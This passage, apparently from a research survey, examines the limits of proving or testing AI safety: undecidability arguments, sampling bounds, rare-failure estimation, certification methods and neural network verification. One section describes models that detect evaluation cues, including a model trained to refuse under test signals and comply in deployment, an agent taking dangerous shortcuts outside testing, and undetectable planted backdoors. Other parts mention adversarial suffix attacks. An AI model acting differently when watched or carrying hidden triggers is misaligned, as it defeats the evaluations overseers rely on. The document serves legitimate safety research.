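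Even some simple programs can't be verified at present. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below $4\times 10^{18}$, but they have no proof either, so nobody can currently certify that the program is safe. To show that a particular language model is unverifiable, a critic would have to show that its safety depends on a question of this kind, which Rice's theorem doesn't do.

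CSER also responds to the assumption about simulating any Turing machine. It argues that developers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved don't require one that does. A proof doesn't need this restriction, though it may be a sensible precaution. For example, the proof about the seL4 kernel holds whatever programs its users run, even though nobody has a general method for determining whether those programs will stop. The proof doesn't have to predict what the programs will do, because the kernel limits what they can affect.

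In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw a broader conclusion from the same theorems. They argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour, and that powerful models will therefore be unpredictable. But a system that is unpredictable in many respects can still provably stay within a limit, as the kernel does.

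The reply from CSER doesn't claim that AI systems will be predictable in practice, and it treats the unintended consequences of complex programs as a serious source of risk.

### Rejecting some safe programs

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that is sound, complete and always finishes, but a sound algorithm can still approve many useful programs and reject the rest. Proof-carrying code works this way, and so does eBPF, which lets the Linux kernel run small extensions much like Necula and Lee's packet filters. The kernel loads only extensions that its verifier can prove safe.

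Pérez-Acle shows that any sound verifier must fail to approve some safe programs. For any such verifier, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. (A program can refer to its own code by a standard construction.) If the verifier accepted any certificate for this program, the program would eventually find it and perform the forbidden action, so the verifier would be unsound. A sound verifier therefore accepts none, the search never ends, and the program is safe but unapproved. The program is not much longer than the verifier. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs against four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and each needed fewer than a thousand extra characters.

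How useful a sound verifier is depends on the programs it has to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a very simple machine. About 1.6% were unsafe, and among the programs he could classify, running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. He also went through all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small instruction set, and sound methods certified 98.2% of them as safe. Toy programs are weak evidence about the code that an AI would write. He claims only that the obstruction rarely arises in ordinary programs, though it always arises in programs written to defeat the verifier. A sound verifier rejects those programs, which makes it less useful but no less safe.

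Some requirements are harder to check than "never perform this action". Two examples are that a program's published output must not depend on a secret and that the program must eventually answer every request. Pérez-Acle proves that finite evidence can't always establish a violation of these either. He advises requiring something the program visibly does, such as calling an audit routine before it writes any data, because a finite record can settle whether it did.

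### Fixed weights and limited inputs

The theorems above concern programs with unlimited time and memory, but a single pass through a language model has limited amounts of both. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the model accepts at most $n$ of them, there are $V+V^2+\dots+V^n$ possible inputs, and the model does a limited amount of arithmetic on each. It can't run the hidden program $P$ for as long as $P$ takes, so the reduction fails. The question is decidable because the same algorithm works for all such models: run the model on every input and check the results. A real language model has far too many inputs for anyone to do this in practice. The question remains decidable when tokens are drawn at random, as long as replies have a maximum length, because there are only finitely many replies to consider.

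| System | Is "never emits the string" decidable? |
|---|---|
| Any program, with unlimited time and memory | No |
| A model with fixed weights, limited inputs and limited replies | Yes, by going through every input |
| A program that always stops but accepts inputs of any length | No |
| An agent with unlimited external memory | No |
| An agent with limited memory | Yes, by listing every state it can reach |

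In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI whose alignment can be decided by an algorithm. They assume a computable "judge" function $J(i,o)$, which returns whether output $o$ is acceptable for input $i$. They first use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine, for every AI model, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. They therefore propose starting from a finite set of models and operations already proved aligned, and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. They also want every system to stop after finitely many steps, which they argue makes alignment and other properties decidable.

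Even for programs that always stop, there is no general test for safety unless the inputs are limited too. Take a program that, on input $n$, runs $P$ for $n$ steps and prints the forbidden string if $P$ has stopped by then, and "OK" otherwise. This program always stops, but it is safe on every input exactly when $P$ never stops, so a test that worked for all such programs would solve the halting problem. The inputs are limited in the example that Melo and colleagues work through, where a network takes inputs of $L$ bits and the judge would have to examine $2^L$ outputs.

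Stopping also carries over from the parts of a system to the whole much more easily than safety does. If every layer of a network takes a fixed amount of time, so does a stack of layers. But two components that each print only half of a forbidden recipe could together print all of it. The properties that Melo and colleagues show carrying over in this way are simple, such as stopping, or keeping a confidence score between 0 and 1. They also describe a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects, which leaves the hard part to whoever writes the judge. They acknowledge that a system that always stops may still be misaligned, and leave the application to language models for future work.

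A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. The preprint *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results on how hard verification problems are. One result is that verifying even simple properties of an idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the worst cases require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann takes such results as evidence against any general procedure for certifying alignment, but notes that they concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

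### Agents, loops and self-modification

A Turing machine consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step, it reads a symbol from the tape and uses the rule for that symbol and its current state to determine what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. If a language model looks up the right rule every time, and the software around it keeps the tape in files that can grow without limit, the two together form a Turing machine, even though the model alone is a finite function.

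With agents, the problem arises without such a contrived setup, because many of them can run code. A user could ask an agent to run program $P$ and post a message when $P$ finishes. If the agent complies, whether it ever posts the message depends on whether $P$ stops. If $P$ can use unlimited time and memory, no algorithm can determine for every such request what the agent will do. A single proof may still cover all requests. For example, if the surrounding software provably deletes the message before it is sent, the agent won't post it, whatever $P$ does.

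Melo and colleagues point out that a chatbot could loop forever even without tools, because nothing guarantees that it will produce the token that ends its reply. Operators therefore cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent runs the model inside a further loop, which needs its own limit. If the software limits the number of rounds, the length of each tool's result and the running time of each tool, the whole run is finite. They also suggest a utility function in which the penalty for continuing grows until it exceeds any possible reward. A step counter seems safer, because the utility function stops only an agent that maximises it. That assumes the trained system pursues the objective its designers specified, which is what Melo and colleagues wanted to verify.

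Real computers have limited memory, so the states that a fixed agent can reach on a completely described machine can in principle be listed, as in the earlier argument, but the list may be far too long. No method avoids this problem in every case. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is right about every program on a machine with $m$ bits of memory needs time on the order of $2^m$ for some of them. The checker also needs at least roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. Under a time limit of $T$ steps, an always-correct checker must spend about $T$ steps on some programs, so in the worst case it can't do much better than running the program in isolation and watching. These limits don't apply to a proof checker, because it doesn't have to settle every case.

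In an unreviewed preprint, Gumbau Mezquita argues that limiting memory doesn't rescue the approach of Melo and colleagues. He accepts that one fixed, finite system is decidable, but thinks a useful guarantee would have to hold across all finite hardware configurations. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic (a standard formal language) that are true in every finite structure. Trakhtenbrot's result is correct, but a developer has to certify the system it deploys, not every finite system that could exist.

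He answers that an advanced AI may rewrite itself, so nobody knows which system will need the certificate next. He represents an update as a function $\Phi$ that turns one version's code into the next version's. Under certain conditions on $\Phi$, he proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system $x$, whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ have the same safety status, meaning both are safe or both are unsafe. He concludes from this that no algorithm can take a system already known to be safe and determine whether its next version will be safe too.

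Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion doesn't follow, and his own example refutes it. In the example, "safe" means "stops on every input", and the update makes every program run forever on all inputs except 0. No updated program is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidable question in the example is whether the system was safe before the update, which the conclusion takes as known. Other update rules do make it undecidable whether the new version is safe. For instance, the new version could run a program stored in the old version and misbehave if that program ever stops. But developers needn't permit such updates. They can require a safety proof for each new version before it runs, much as in Omohundro's scaffolding strategy, though this causes delays and rejects some good updates. Gumbau Mezquita allows that his theorem may not apply if a system can choose only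 from a small, fixed set of changes.

He also argues that any verifier that finishes must have examined only finitely many inputs, so a system could always misbehave on one that the verifier missed. This is true only of verifiers that observe a system's behaviour without reading its code. For example, the three-case proof about the clamp function would cover infinitely many inputs if the function accepted whole numbers of any size.

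### What a trained network lacks

The replies to the halting argument rely heavily on design. CSER recommends writing code so that it is easier to verify, but that advice comes too late for a network that is already trained. This suggests a different objection that doesn't depend on any theorem about arbitrary programs. Proofs about software such as seL4 draw on its modules, its invariants and its programmers' reasons. Training doesn't provide these, or at least not in a readable form. As a result, for networks as large as today's language models, proofs of most requirements that matter to safety are too long or too hard to find with current methods.

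This is an empirical claim about difficulty. It may hold for only some networks and requirements, and better methods could make it false.

A small network shows what is missing. Many networks are built from units that compute $\text{relu}(x)=\max(0,x)$, which is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it. Two such units are enough for the clamp function from the beginning of this report, if it takes real numbers:

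$$\text{clamp}(x)=\text{relu}(x)-\text{relu}(x-100).$$

The function bends at 0 and at 100 because somebody designed it that way, and the proof has the same three cases as before. Now suppose training fits a network with 100 such units in one layer to examples of the same function. The result is a chain of up to 101 straight pieces, with bends wherever training put them. No single unit sets the upper limit. To prove that the output stays between 0 and 100 for inputs in some interval, we have to compute it at every bend in the interval and at both ends, which is up to 102 points. If the output at one of them is 100.004, the specification is false. That could easily happen, since training pushes outputs towards the examples but doesn't enforce a limit.

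A computer can check 102 points almost instantly. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially as networks gain inputs and layers, and then a proof needs some fact that covers many pieces at once. In seL4, the invariants were such facts. For a trained network, someone would first have to discover one, and it might not exist. The desired statement may also be false, as it is when the output reaches 100.004.

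People who disagree about much else, including Tegmark and Omohundro, accept something close to this objection. Melo and colleagues recommend designing architectures with built-in guarantees rather than interpreting models after training. So far this view is mostly informed opinion, although the scarcity of useful proofs about large networks is consistent with it.

Networks are simpler than kernels in some respects. A standard network has no pointers, and a single pass runs through a fixed series of operations, so some properties follow from the architecture whatever the weights are. For example, the probabilities for the next token always add up to one (in exact arithmetic). Developers could also change training to produce networks whose properties have shorter proofs. And machines now write proofs that no person would have the patience for, such as Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last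 Theorem. But a human proof of that theorem already existed, and there is no such argument to start from for the weights of a language model.

For a fixed requirement, researchers can measure how quickly the shortest known proof gets longer as networks get larger, and whether a different training method slows that growth. These measurements would help answer the question more than analogies can. Turing's and Rice's results don't rule out a capable model whose proofs grow only in proportion to its size. If someone trained one, the objection would be much weaker.

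## Why a model cannot be questioned exhaustively, and what a sample shows

Running a finite model on every possible input would settle what it does, but there are far too many inputs. Testers run it on a sample instead, which supports a precise but limited conclusion about how often it fails.

### Counting the prompts

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of prompts that are exactly 20 tokens long, roughly a sentence, is

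$$50{,}000^{20}\approx 10^{94}.$$

At $10^{18}$ queries a second, running all of them would take about $3\times 10^{68}$ years. Real services are far slower. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that deployed models process billions of queries a day, and a billion a day is about 11,600 a second.

Twenty tokens is also a very short prompt. The longest context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) are now a million tokens or more. The number of possible million-token prompts has about 4.7 million digits.

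Most of these prompts are gibberish, but leaving them out would still leave too many long prompts to test. If only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each point, there would be $10^{20}$ sensible prompts of 20 tokens, which the imaginary machine would finish in 100 seconds, but $10^{100}$ sensible prompts of 100 tokens. Testers can't safely ignore gibberish anyway, because some automated attacks swap tokens one at a time until the model complies, often producing prompts that make no sense to a human reader.

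Running each prompt once wouldn't be enough either, because the software usually draws the reply at random. (A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.) *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows about $V^L$ replies of up to $L$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the 128-token limit used in the paper's experiments, a single prompt has about $10^{601}$ possible replies.

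The software feeds all earlier messages back to the model with each new one, so every conversation is another long prompt, which includes the model's own randomly sampled replies. An agent's prompt also contains web pages and files that other people wrote. Testers who try only opening messages therefore miss most of the inputs the model will receive.

None of this rules out a proof, which can cover many inputs at once.

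### What a clean sample shows

Let $p$ be the probability that the model fails on a prompt drawn at random from some distribution, such as everyday use. If testers draw $n$ prompts independently, they see no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. After a clean run they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of $p$ that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

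Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate is above $3/n$, a clean run happens less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the limit. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which replaces the 5% with 2.5% and gives a limit of about $3.7/n$.

With 95% confidence, one million clean trials show only that the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million. At a billion queries a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the trials can't establish that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need 3 billion clean trials. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% requires a much smaller increase in trials, because the limit for $n$ clean trials only rises from $3/n$ to about $7/n$.

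If the failures are spelling mistakes, 3,000 a day hardly matter, but if they are instructions that help somebody build a weapon, even one might be too many. Großmann adds that counting failures can understate the damage, because an AI system that copies itself could spread one failure to many other systems.

### How the assumptions fail

The rule of three needs independent draws, the same distribution in testing as in use, and a judge that recognises every failure.

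Test prompts are often not independent. Suppose testers produce a million prompts by writing 1,000 templates and varying each one 1,000 times. If the variants of a template nearly always pass or fail together, the testers have only about 1,000 independent trials. Their upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.3%, or 3 million failures a day rather than 3,000.

Nobody can read a million replies, so the judge is usually another model or a list of keywords. A judge that catches only half of the failures, at random, doubles the limit on the failure rate to $6/n$. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, a clean run sets no limit on how often that kind occurs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a statistical framework for judges that make mistakes. Its certificates hold relative to human-labelled calibration data, so any bias in the labels carries over to the certificates.

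An adversary who chooses the prompts is a bigger problem. Suppose one prompt in 10 billion makes the model reveal something dangerous. A million random trials would almost certainly miss it, and in ordinary use it would come up about once every ten days. But an attacker who discovers the prompt can send it a thousand times in an afternoon and then publish it. The failure rate on the attacker's queries is close to 100%, and the limit estimated from random trials doesn't apply to them. Großmann also cites a 2023 result by Wolf and colleagues that, within their framework, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour with a nonzero probability. If a model samples from the full vocabulary, that would include every possible reply.

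### Estimating failures too rare to see

Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. If the number of samples $n$ is much smaller than $1/p$, where $p$ is the true failure rate, testers will nearly always count zero failures, whether $p$ is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that estimate rare failures better than ordinary sampling does with the same number of runs. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. They counted a run as a failure if the model gave a chosen token the highest score after a random prompt from one of eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words picked independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and distribution. They then selected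 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each method 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would usually produce no failures.

One family of methods, importance sampling, draws prompts from a different distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the difference. If $P(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ in the original distribution and $Q(x)$ its probability in the new one, then

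$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\right].$$

For example, if one trial in 100 fails under $Q$, and the failing prompts are 10 million times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, the estimate is $10^{-9}$. The other family of methods, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability without looking for failing prompts. Its best version records the network's final internal activity on ordinary prompts, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different prompts. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

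Both families did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find a prompt that makes the model fail. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding a prompt that leads to a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A well-hidden failure in a language model might be similar, so they remain interested in the other family.

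Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They report that searches for failing prompts often find none for the rarest tokens, which gives an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. Their own method splits a rare event into more likely stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities. Nine stages with a probability of one in ten each, for example, give one in a billion. This method was more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally accurate on the two-layer model. Recombination could score better when underestimates were heavily penalised, which is probably the right way to score for safety, because it tends to overestimate. These experiments cover only single tokens from very small models, so they are a long way from estimating how often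 a large model writes a dangerous reply.

Jones and colleagues worked with commercial models from 2024. For each query they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This extracts information even from a clean test. A query that got a refusal may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful answer, and another a one-in-a-billion chance. They transform each elicitation probability $p_i$ into a score

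$$\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$$

and observe that, among the riskiest queries, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the scale of deployment.

They tried this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. In most of these experiments, the behaviour was producing one particular harmful sentence, because its probability can be computed in a single run. A smaller experiment, which sampled whole replies and checked them for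 keywords, also gave accurate forecasts.

A failure can be likely across many queries even if it is unlikely on each one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where the total risk was high even when no single query often elicited the harmful output.

These forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution. They also aren't bounds, because if a model misbehaves only after a trigger phrase that no test query contains, the ten highest scores may not reveal the problem. A developer could sensibly use the method to decide what to fix before release, but not to prove that a release is safe.

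### Certificates for stated prompts

Other researchers prove limits for a set or distribution of prompts that they state in advance. An early example is the erase-and-check filter from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). If an attacker adds up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, the filter removes zero, one, two and so on up to $d$ tokens from the end, and runs a safety classifier on each version. One version is the original harmful prompt, so if the classifier flags it, the filter blocks the attack whatever the attacker added. The filter covers more than $50{,}000^d$ possible additions with only $d+1$ checks.

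Each extra check adds running time and another chance of blocking a harmless prompt. If the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere, a prompt of 100 tokens has about $1.7\times10^{13}$ versions to check with ten tokens erased.

A statistical certificate covers only the distribution of prompts that the testers specify. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which testers draw $N$ prompts independently from that distribution, count the acceptable replies and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the true share. By the rule of three, if they draw about 300 prompts and every reply is acceptable, they can certify with 95% confidence that at least 99% of replies in the distribution are acceptable. The certificate is valid even if real users behave differently, so readers have to judge for themselves whether the distribution resembles real attacks.

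Nazeri and colleagues study the randomness in a model's replies to a single fixed prompt. They treat the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that reply. The sum of the probabilities of the harmful replies found so far is a lower bound on the probability of harm. A rough guide to which branches look harmful speeds up the search. If the guide is bad, the bound is weaker but still valid.

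In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and put the probability of one between 0 and 5.2%. With the same budget, the researchers' search proved that the probability was at least $4.25\times10^{-7}$, or about one in 2.4 million. Such a search can prove that a model is able to give a harmful reply, but no model can pass it as a safety test, because a lower bound of zero is true whatever the probability is.

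In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) find both lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable reply by adding up the probabilities of acceptable replies as well as unacceptable ones. Suppose the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 0.7, the unacceptable ones have 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 is unresolved. Then the probability of an acceptable reply is between 0.7 and 0.9. Their program always extends the most likely unfinished reply, and they prove that no other search of this type can resolve everything above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

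They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. A prompt counted as "risky" if the probability of an acceptable reply was below 90%, and as "safe" otherwise. For Llama-3.3-70B, the program certified 279 of the toxicity prompts as risky and one as safe, and left 20 undecided. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it certified 93 as risky and 74 as safe, and left 133 undecided. The prompts came from deliberately difficult benchmarks and had adversarial instructions added in front, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

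A model called "safe" here may still give an unacceptable reply one time in ten. To certify a limit of 3 in a million, the search would have to account for all but three millionths of the probability of all possible replies. The replies in these tests were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows explosively as replies get longer.

They also combine the two approaches by drawing prompts at random from a stated distribution and bounding the replies to each. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy distribution are risky for every one of the five models. For insecure code, the figure is at least 27%. So far, these methods have been much better at certifying that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. This is to be expected, because a few likely bad replies are enough to show that a model is unsafe, while showing that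 it is safe requires ruling out bad replies across nearly everything it might say.

| Certificate | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* | Harmful prompts that the classifier flags on their own, with any addition up to a stated length | Paraphrases, longer additions, and harmful prompts that the classifier misses |
| The statistical procedure in *Lumos* | The share of acceptable replies over a stated distribution, at a stated confidence | Every other distribution, including one that an attacker chooses |
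| Nazeri and colleagues | The minimum probability of a harmful reply to one prompt, for fixed sampling settings and a maximum length | How much higher the probability is, and all other prompts |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, one prompt | A range for the probability of an acceptable reply, at temperature 1 and up to a maximum length | Other prompts, other temperatures and longer replies |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, many prompts | The minimum share of risky prompts in a stated distribution, at a stated confidence | Whether the remaining prompts are safe |

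Every row also depends on how harmful prompts or replies are identified. Wadhwa and colleagues show that a plausible method can easily be wrong. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester might check the reasoning instead of the answer. In two such models, 22% and 49% of the chains of reasoning that contained acceptable draft code led to an answer that the program certified as risky.

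### When the model can recognise a test

A model might treat test prompts differently from real ones. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if two models behave identically in every interaction a test can reach, given whatever cues the test provides, then their test results have the same distribution, even if the models behave differently elsewhere. No analysis of those results can distinguish the two models, and running more trials of the same kind doesn't help.

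The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, so its importance depends on whether such pairs of models exist. Santos-Grueiro gives two examples. In one, an agent in a simulated grid world has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but in deployment they appear only half the time. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, while another takes a dangerous shortcut whenever it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in testing and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

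The other example is Llama-3.2-3B, which Santos-Grueiro trained to print a "refuse" label when the instructions before the prompt signalled an evaluation and a "comply" label when they signalled deployment. The model chose the right label every time on new prompts. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the signal, it chose the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and printed no valid label in two thirds of the 2,880, so the switch between labels depended on the signal's wording. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a switch when someone sets out to create one, but Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that models develop it by themselves.

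A weaker effect may occur without a deliberate switch. According to Großmann, Deckenbach and colleagues found in 2026 that models refuse harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks after fine-tuning (additional training) on texts that describe evaluation procedures. Such texts are easy to find online, so benchmark scores may somewhat overstate how safely models behave in use.

A model can respond differently to a test only if its input contains some sign that it is being tested, and Santos-Grueiro derives a bound from this. Let $I$ be the information, in nats, that the model's input carries about whether it is in a test or in use. Then the probability of any response can differ between the two by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. Testers can lower $I$ by making tests resemble real use, for instance by replaying real conversations. The bound is useful for common failures, since $I=0.005$ limits the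 difference to 10 percentage points. But limiting it to 3 in a million would require $I$ to be below $4.5\times10^{-12}$, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that.

Santos-Grueiro thinks behavioural tests find real failures and support claims about the conditions under which testers ran them. To support claims about other conditions, testers would need evidence from inside the model as well as from its replies. Even a thorough search may miss deliberate sabotage. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant some flaws that no efficient test can find.

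## What verification tools can prove about a neural network

A verification tool analyses a whole region of inputs at once, whereas a sample of prompts can miss a flaw that appears on one input in 10 billion. For example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is stored as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If each number may change by at most 2, the picture has about $10^{2147}$ variants. For some small image classifiers, a tool can prove within seconds that all of these variants get the same label.

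This property is local robustness. For a picture $x^*$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, it requires

$$\text{label}(x)=\text{label}(x^*)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \max_i |x_i-x^*_i|\le\varepsilon.$$

Tools usually let the numbers vary continuously, so the region contains infinitely many inputs.

### How a tool covers infinitely many inputs

Most tools use abstract interpretation, which *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes as a theory for verifying properties of a program without running it. The tool starts with a simplified description of all the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, an overapproximation of the network's possible outputs, meaning a set that includes all of them and possibly others.

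The simplest description is a range for each number. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and computes

$$y=\text{relu}(x_1-x_2)+\text{relu}(x_2-x_1).$$

Interval arithmetic does the calculation with ranges instead of numbers.

1. Both $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ lie between −1 and 1.
2. The relu function turns negative numbers into 0, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1.
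3. The sum $y$ therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This range is sound but twice as wide as it should be. The two units can never both be positive, and interval arithmetic doesn't account for that, just as it didn't account for both $x$'s in $x-x+50$ being the same number. A tool that used only these ranges couldn't prove that $y$ stays below 1.5, even though $y$ always does.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the first unit outputs $x_1-x_2$ and the second outputs 0, so $y$ lies between 0 and 1. If $x_1<x_2$, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs $x_2-x_1$, so $y$ again lies between 0 and 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so the true range is 0 to 1.

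If a larger network contains $n$ such pairs, each with its own two inputs, and later layers mix their outputs, there are $2^n$ combinations to check, because each pair can be in either case independently of the others. With 100 pairs there are about $10^{30}$, and checking a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years. If the network only added up the $n$ outputs instead of mixing them, a tool could treat each pair separately and avoid this growth. The tool also only has to split units whose input can be both positive and negative within the region, since any other unit acts as a straight line there.

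### Constraint solving, linear bounds, and branch and bound

Reluplex, which Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to avoid most of the splits. It searches for a counterexample with an extended version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. At first it treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and ignores the rule that connects them. If these looser constraints have no solution, there is no counterexample and the property holds. If they do have a solution, Reluplex corrects the units that break the rule, one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it many times.

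Most of the strongest current tools rely on linear bounds. In the example, write $z=x_1-x_2$, which lies between −1 and 1. On that range, the graph of $\text{relu}(z)$ never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends. The same goes for $\text{relu}(-z)$, so

$$\text{relu}(z)\le\frac{z+1}{2},\qquad \text{relu}(-z)\le\frac{-z+1}{2},\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad y\le 1.$$

The $z$'s cancel, so the tool gets the exact upper limit without any split. Zonotopes achieve something similar by writing every quantity in terms of the same unknowns. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents them as an efficient improvement on intervals.

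Linear bounds aren't always this tight. At $z=0$ the true value of $y$ is 0, but the bound is still 1. In a deep network, the slack in each layer's bounds widens the input ranges for the next layer, and after many layers the bounds may be too wide to prove anything.

Branch and bound combines linear bounds with splitting:

1. Compute bounds for the whole region. If they satisfy the requirement, the proof is finished.
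2. Otherwise, search for an input that breaks the requirement. If one turns up, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles the question, split the problem in two, either by halving the range of an input or by fixing whether one unit is on or off. Then start again on each part.

For relu networks, this procedure is complete if it has unlimited time, because once it has fixed every unit, the network is linear on that part of the region and an exact answer is easy to compute. The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Its α's are the slopes of the lower bounding lines, which it adjusts to make the final bound as tight as possible, and its β's add the conditions from the splits to the calculation. It runs thousands of these calculations in parallel on GPUs.

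### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also showed that, for ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region leads to an output that breaks a given linear requirement. This means that a "yes" can be confirmed quickly, but an algorithm that always answered quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired some flaws in the original proof in 2021 and showed that the problem remains this hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. They separately showed the same for networks whose weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value.

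Verifying a neural network can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. For the clause "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\text{relu}(b-a-c)$ outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. With one such unit for each clause, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when every clause holds. Two more units per variable can rule out values between 0 and 1, because $\text{relu}(x)-\text{relu}(2x-1)$ is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A method that could always verify such networks quickly could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

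So unless P equals NP, every algorithm will be slow on some networks. A counterexample to a robustness claim is easy to check by running the network on it. But unless another widely believed conjecture is false, some true robustness claims have no short proof for a checker to verify.

Neither result shows that any particular network is hard to verify. If no unit changes sign within the region, a single pass through the network settles the matter. Difficulty also depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. An always-positive unit with output $z$ could be replaced by $c+\text{relu}(z-c)-\text{relu}(c-z)$, which has the same value but adds two units that may need a split. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a program that makes networks harder to verify in this general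 way without changing their behaviour. Their competition also included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. (Puzzles of that size are no great challenge for modern solvers, so this is a modest achievement.)

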